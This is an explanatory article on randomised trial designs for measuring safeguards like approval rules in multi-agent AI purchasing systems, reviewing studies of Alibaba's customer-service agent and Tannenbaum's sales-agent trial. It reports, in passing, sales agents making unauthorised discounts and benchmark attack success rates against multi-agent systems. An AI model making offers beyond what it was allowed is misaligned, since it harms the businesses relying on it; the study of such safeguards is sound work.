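Persistent memory does not harm this design as long as it stays within a team. If an agent corrects its own team's file and the correction lasts for months, that is part of the rule's effect. The design fails if the correction reaches teams without the rule, for instance through a shared list of known fraudsters. Old errors also make teams differ before the trial starts. The company can reduce this problem by pairing teams with similar past error rates and assigning one team in each pair to the rule.

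### Switching the safeguard on and off

A company with only one team can randomise time instead. In a switchback experiment, the whole system has the safeguard during some blocks of time and not during others. For the approval rule, the company would:

1. fix the length of the blocks before the trial starts
2. toss a coin for each block, so that neighbouring blocks sometimes get the same condition
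3. decide how long the effects of one block could last into the next, and leave that much time out of the analysis at the start of each block
4. calculate one error rate for each block and compare blocks with and without the rule.

*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a higher fare on 20,000 ride requests, divided into 20 blocks of 1,000. The first 200 requests in a block may reflect the previous fare, because drivers have not yet moved in response to the new one. The company therefore analyses only the last 800 in each block. The 20,000 requests provide only 20 independent assignments, one per block.

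Their test requires that future assignments don't affect current outcomes. If purchasing staff knew that approval would be off tomorrow, they might hurry a risky order through today or hold it back, so the company should keep the schedule secret.

The test also needs a limit on how long effects carry over. If that limit is longer than a block, analysts have to join neighbouring blocks into longer sections and keep only the sections whose blocks all had the same condition. Suppose the ride-hailing company joins its 20 blocks into 10 sections of two. Each section has a 50% chance of getting the same fare throughout, so on average 5 remain. Like five pairs of runs, 5 sections can't give a two-sided p-value below about 0.06. A typical trial therefore could not reach significance at the 5% level, however well the fare worked.

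Liu and Zhong also show how to test the limit on how long effects last. The analyst checks whether assignments more than one period ago still affect outcomes, then more than two, and so on, and stops when the test no longer detects an effect. This gives only a lower bound, because a short trial may easily miss effects that last longer.

#### When memory outlasts the gap

In the example of the false account number, if the supplier gets one payment each weekday, tossing a coin each morning is exactly as biased as tossing one for each order. The first day with approval corrects the file for the rest of the week, so the expected number of wrongful payments is again 0.97, all on days without approval.

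An error that lasts three weeks, like the forged change of bank details described earlier, would still cross between weekly blocks. Weekly blocks would solve the problem only if the supplier complained about every false number in the same week it entered the file. If corrected entries take months to go wrong again, the company would need gaps of several months between blocks, and switching would no longer be practical.

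Two benchmark studies suggest that agents' histories can have large and lasting effects. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tests what happens when one model takes over another's work. On a web-shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.1 alone but 28.7 when it inherited the history of a much weaker model. Replacing the history with a summary raised the score only to 37.0. On a web-search task, the loss was only about 2 points, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

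In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model worked through 15 simulated science tasks and updated its memory after each one. Faulty entries accumulated almost from the start, and the memory never caught up with one built from the current task alone. Neither study tested a safeguard, but both give a reason to doubt that a weekend is long enough for agents to forget a week under the approval rule.

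Theoretical work on these trials often assumes that the effects of earlier conditions fade. In *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference*, Jia, Frazier and colleagues (2025) study trials that assign groups afresh in each time block while the connections between people change. They assume that the effect of a system's starting state shrinks by at least a constant factor each period. If it shrinks by 18% a day, about 14% is left after ten days. But the effect of a false account number doesn't shrink if nobody corrects it. They also assume that treatment doesn't change who affects whom, whereas an approval rule makes agents deal with each other more.

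Leaving out the start of each block can cause another problem. Li points out that users adapt to a model during a trial, so dropping early interactions gives more weight to later ones, when the two groups may be doing quite different work. If staff gradually send harder orders to the agents during blocks with approval, the last days of those blocks will contain the hardest orders. The company should report the mix of orders as well as the error rate.

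#### Switching several teams at once

A company with a few separate teams can combine the two designs. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Amazon staff, describes a design that switches many products between conditions over time. In each period, a fixed share of the products gets the treatment, and every product gets it the same number of times. With four purchasing teams, two would have the rule each week, and each team would have it in half the weeks. Differences between teams and between weeks then largely cancel out. In simulations and on sales data, this balance made estimates more precise than separate coin tosses did.

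The method assumes that one product's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome and that carry-over has a known length. The amount of usable data falls quickly as carry-over gets longer. If effects last two weeks, a team's results for a week can be used only if the team had the same condition in that week and the two before it. When a separate coin toss sets the condition each week, this happens a quarter of the time.

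### Introducing the safeguard in random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every team starts without the safeguard, and the teams then adopt it in random order. With five purchasing teams, the company could record four weeks without the rule, introduce it to one randomly chosen team, and add another every four weeks until all five had it. Each week, analysts compare the teams that have the rule with those still waiting.

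When a trial gives a rule to more teams over time, analysts have to compare teams with and without the rule in the same week. If the vendor improved the model halfway through, a simple average of all weeks with the rule would look better partly because more of those weeks came after the improvement.

Randomising the order in which teams adopt the safeguard keeps managers from starting with the worst team. The design is also easier to defend than a permanent control group, because every team eventually gets the safeguard. But it requires several teams. Three teams can adopt the safeguard in only six orders, so an exact permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Five teams can adopt it in 120 orders, which lowers the minimum to 1/120, or about 0.008.

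No team gives up the rule after adopting it, so corrections don't carry over into periods without the rule, as they can in a switchback. Persistent memory still causes two problems. If teams share memory, the first team's corrections also help the teams still waiting. If the effect grows as each team corrects its file, an analysis that assumes a constant effect would mix the first month's benefit with the fifth month's. The company should estimate the effect separately for each month since adoption, which requires more teams.

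Errors made before a team's start date also carry over. If a false account number is already in the file when approval begins, results from the first few weeks reflect how well the rule handles old errors as well as new ones.

### How long a trial would take

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in wrongful payments from 1% to 0.5%. It wants an 80% chance of a significant result if the fall is real, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If orders were independent, the number needed in each condition would be

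n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is 0.01 and p₁ is 0.005. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. This gives about 4,670 orders per condition, or 9,340 in total, which would take 19 weeks at 500 a week. To detect a fall to only 0.75%, the company would need about 21,800 orders per condition and 87 weeks.

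These figures assume that orders don't affect one another, so they are too optimistic for the purchasing agents. If the company randomises by day, with 100 orders a day and a correlation of 0.01 between orders on the same day, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, and the trial needs about twice as many orders. The table compares this with weekly blocks, and with a more common outcome whose rate falls from 5% to 2.5%.

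| Outcome and unit assigned | Correlation within a block | Orders per condition | Weeks at 500 orders a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payments, separate orders | None | 4,670 | 19 |
| Wrongful payments, days of 100 orders | 0.01 | 9,290 | 37 |
| Wrongful payments, weeks of 500 orders | 0.01 | 27,970 | 112 |
| More common outcome, days of 100 orders | 0.01 | 1,800 | 7 |

The correlation might be lower across a week than within a day, in which case weekly blocks would need less than 112 weeks. But these figures leave out the time lost to gaps between blocks, and they assume that the blocks are independent.

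A company with ten times as many orders would finish sooner, but the trial would still take about 21 weeks, because each day would hold 1,000 orders and the design effect would rise to about 11. Like a run in a test copy, a day can't provide more information than 100 independent orders at this correlation, so the company mainly needs more days.

The same limit applies to teams. With a correlation of 0.01 between orders in the same team, the company would need at least 47 teams in each condition, no matter how long the trial lasted.

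A long trial also exposes suppliers and the company to errors. If the rule halves the error rate, the 4,670 orders without it would produce about 47 wrongful payments, and the rule would have prevented roughly 23 of them. The 37-week version would allow about 46 preventable wrongful payments.

### Measuring more frequent events

The company could shorten the trial by measuring a precursor, a more common event that tends to come before the incident. For example, 5% of the payments the agents submit might have an account number that doesn't match the supplier's invoice, though only one in five of these turns out to be wrongful. The company could detect a halving of this mismatch rate in about 7 weeks, even with daily blocks (the last case in the table).

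The precursor has to occur after the safeguard acts, so bad payments that the agents propose would be the wrong outcome for testing an approval rule, which acts after a payment is proposed.

A fall in precursors also doesn't guarantee a fall in harm. Suppose there are 25 mismatched payments a week, of which 5 are wrongful and 20 have harmless typing errors. If the approving agent stops 12 of the harmless ones and none of the wrongful ones, mismatches fall by almost half but the company loses just as much money. The company should trace a sample of mismatched payments in both conditions, and keep counting wrongful payments even though the trial is too short to show whether they fell.

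Language models that do this counting can introduce errors too. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a report by a small Japanese calligraphy business on its own multi-agent system, found that the number of failures an AI reviewer detected changed by 30–50% when it was run weeks apart with the same instructions. If the purchasing company graded each block as it ended, such changes could look like an effect of the rule. This is another reason to grade payments from both conditions together, in mixed order.

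### Rules for stopping early

Managers who stop a trial early because the results look promising risk being misled by chance. If they test for an effect five times, at equal intervals, and stop the first time the p-value drops below 0.05, a useless safeguard has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. Stopping when the results happen to be good also makes a useful safeguard look more effective than it is.

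The simplest solution is to analyse the benefit only once, at the planned end, while checking for harm throughout. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which describes a trial of AI sales agents on 100 websites, reports that nobody analysed the main outcomes before the end, but that the trial was checked weekly for signs of harm. These checks used a sequential test, which keeps the chance of a false alarm fixed however often someone looks.

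The trial paused an agent on a site if it made unauthorised offers in more than 0.1% of conversations, if complaints exceeded three times the site's earlier rate, or if a reviewer judged that a single incident risked serious harm to a customer. It paused agents on two sites for a total of five days because of unauthorised discounts. Visitors to those sites stayed in the analysis in their original groups. Removing them would have made the agents look better by excluding the sites with known problems.

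The purchasing company could write similar rules before it starts. In 1,000 orders with an error rate of 1%, it should expect 10 wrongful payments, and the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3% if the errors are independent. It could therefore pause the trial if either condition reaches 20 wrongful payments in its first 1,000 orders. It should stop the trial immediately if either condition makes a single payment to a sanctioned firm.

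### An experiment with Alibaba's customer service workers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The experiment randomly assigned workers, based on their employee ID, either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent that handled some of them. The agent could take only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats. When the agent ran into trouble, a monitoring algorithm could transfer the chat to the worker, or the worker could take it over.

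The researchers recorded 14 days before the agent was introduced and 17 days with it, and compared the changes in the two groups of workers. They measured how long chats lasted, how customers rated them on a five-point scale, and how often customers came back with the same problem within a week.

| Chats | Change in typical duration | Change in rating (95% interval) | Change in repeat contacts, percentage points (95% interval) |
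|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests the agent could take | −15% | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) |
| Requests only workers could take | −2% | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |
| All chats | −3% | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) |

The intervals come from the paper's standard errors, and the durations are converted from its log-scale results. Wang and colleagues read those results directly as percentages, which makes little difference for small effects. But for chats the agent finished alone, they report a 64.6% reduction in duration, when the correct figure is about 48%.

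The improvement in the other chats is a measured case of interference. Workers who supervised the agent switched away from their own chats less often, so customers who never dealt with the agent got better service. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the comparison chats might also have improved, which would have made the agent look less effective than it was. Randomising workers avoided this because the effect was confined to each worker's own chats.

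Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether customers' problems got solved. That conclusion is too strong for the standard requests, where the interval includes an increase of 5 repeat contacts per 100 chats. The increase was significant when they analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

They also draw conclusions about when human intervention works. When a worker took over because a request was too difficult for the agent, ratings were about the same as for similar chats that workers had handled throughout. When the algorithm handed over a chat because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and the repeat contact rate was 6 percentage points higher. But the handovers were not randomised. The researchers matched these chats to other workers' chats on twelve characteristics, but matching can't identify the customers who would have become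 frustrated with a human too, so the gap may reflect difficult customers as well as late intervention.

The trial also randomised the agent and its human supervisor together, so it measures the effect of introducing both. No group had an unsupervised agent, so the trial cannot show what supervision contributes. The paper reports 345 workers in the control group and 302 with the agent, but its summary table implies the reverse. Alibaba ran the experiment and employs one of the five authors.

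### Sales agents on 100 websites

Tannenbaum's trial ran from May to September 2026 and randomised 14.8 million visitors. Each visitor saw no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface, tools and safety filters. On 20 sites, some visitors could instead chat with the site's own sales staff. Returning visitors stayed in the same group. The main analysis kept all visitors in their assigned groups, including the 92% who never used the chat.

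Across the 85 sites that sold things directly, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who used the chat, the share who bought something, made a booking or became a sales lead (the conversion rate) was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2 (16.9% to 26.3%). Javo's rate was about the same as the human staff's, at 11.26% against 11.20%.

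Comparing only visitors who used the chat is normally unsafe, because an agent can affect who uses it. Tannenbaum could do this for the two AI agents because visitors saw the same greeting and wrote their first message before either model had replied. A company that sends only suspicious payments for approval can apply the same idea by flagging payments the same way in both conditions and randomly choosing which flagged payments to review.

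Visitors could still affect each other on hotel and rental sites. If a visitor with Javo books the last room, a visitor without it can't. A hotel that sells out every night could then appear to gain from the agent while earning no more than before. Tannenbaum planned to repeat the analysis without sold-out dates, but acknowledged that this wouldn't remove the problem entirely.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, far above the 1–4% that Tannenbaum had predicted, yet only about 8% of visitors saw a difference between the two. On the trial's planning assumptions, those visitors would account for about 29% of sales, so a 21.6% rise in their conversion rate would raise total sales by only about 6%. Javo's buyers would also have to spend much more per order to produce the rest of the reported gain. The figures also imply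 that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6% compared with no agent.

The plan allowed Javo's conversion rate to be up to 10% below the human staff's, but the results use a limit of 7%. The reported interval, −5.0% to +6.0%, is within both limits, but the change is missing from the paper's list of deviations from its plan. Tannenbaum, the sole author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and he does not claim that the study was registered or its statistics independently reviewed. The results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

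Both AI agents had the same safety filters, so the trial can't show what the filters prevented. Measuring that would have required a group without them.

### The missing trial

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a safeguard among interacting agents. A limited search of research preprints found no live trial that does, though companies may have run one without publishing it.

Some of the closest published work, by Kachuee and colleagues, measured the effects of individual parts of a safeguard for multi-agent systems, but on benchmarks rather than in live service. Protecting each agent separately cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 7.8%, and adding a check on whether messages suited an agent's role cut it to 5.1%. Fixed rules about routing, message format and capabilities had almost no effect alone, leaving the rate at 26.4%. A company could use these results to decide which part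 to test first in live service.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studies Moltbook, a public social network with over two million registered AI agents. These agents interact in live service, but the study only observes them and does not assign a safeguard. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews controlled experiments, including randomised trials of coding assistants, software that writes up medical consultations, and tools that support clinical decisions. These trials mostly measure how AI affects its users. Randomisation is easier in that case because each person can be a separate unit.

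### Whether a small company can run a live trial

*It's Not a Missing Rule* argues that a months-long controlled trial of a working team of people and agents is "not something anyone can run". The paper studies a calligraphy business with two people and about a dozen AI roles, such as site engineering and customer relationships. The agents share one set of documents, their only memory between sessions. The business depends on the system every day, and the owners kept fixing it while they studied it.

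Randomised trials are possible in some live services. Alibaba ran one for 17 days with working people and an AI agent, and Tannenbaum reports one that lasted five months. But Alibaba's trial had hundreds of workers and Tannenbaum's had millions of visitors, while the calligraphy business has one team with one memory.

The business could still randomise some things. The report describes automatic checks that block a particular action, such as fetching a PDF with a tool known to invent the contents. A coin toss at the start of each conversation could decide whether one such check is on. This would work best for checks whose effect ends with the conversation, because anything the agents write in the shared documents carries over to later conversations. The business would have to keep protections against serious harm switched on throughout.

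Failures are frequent enough for the business to run a randomised trial. AI reviewers found at least one failure in about 22% of the conversations in the larger sample, and the business records about 800 conversations a month. If conversations were independent, the trial would need about 350 of them, roughly two weeks of work, to detect a safeguard that halved this rate. Dependence between conversations could easily double or triple that number, but the trial would still be possible.

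Testing safeguards against rare failures would take much longer. The business counted 19 occasions in five months when the team worked out something it already knew. At that rate, about 0.5% of conversations, detecting the effect of a safeguard that halved such failures would take nearly 20,000 conversations, or about two years. The business used three successive versions of the same model during the five-month study, so after two years it would probably be running quite a different system from the one it started with.

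The business ran a controlled comparison outside live service. It replayed real moments of failure 192 times, with and without the relevant written rule, on three models of different ability. With the strongest model, the failure rate was 9% without the rule and 3% with it. If the replays were evenly divided, those rates represent 3 failures in 32 and 1 in 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the report, readers should trust only the direction of the difference. But mistakes in replays do little harm compared with live ones, and the business could run several hundred more replays.

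A single small deployment can't randomise separate teams, and it can't use a switchback to test a rule whose effects stay in the agents' memory. The vendor of its software may be able to randomise across customers instead. If 100 customers run similar agents with separate memories, the vendor could introduce a safeguard to them in random order and measure its average effect across them.
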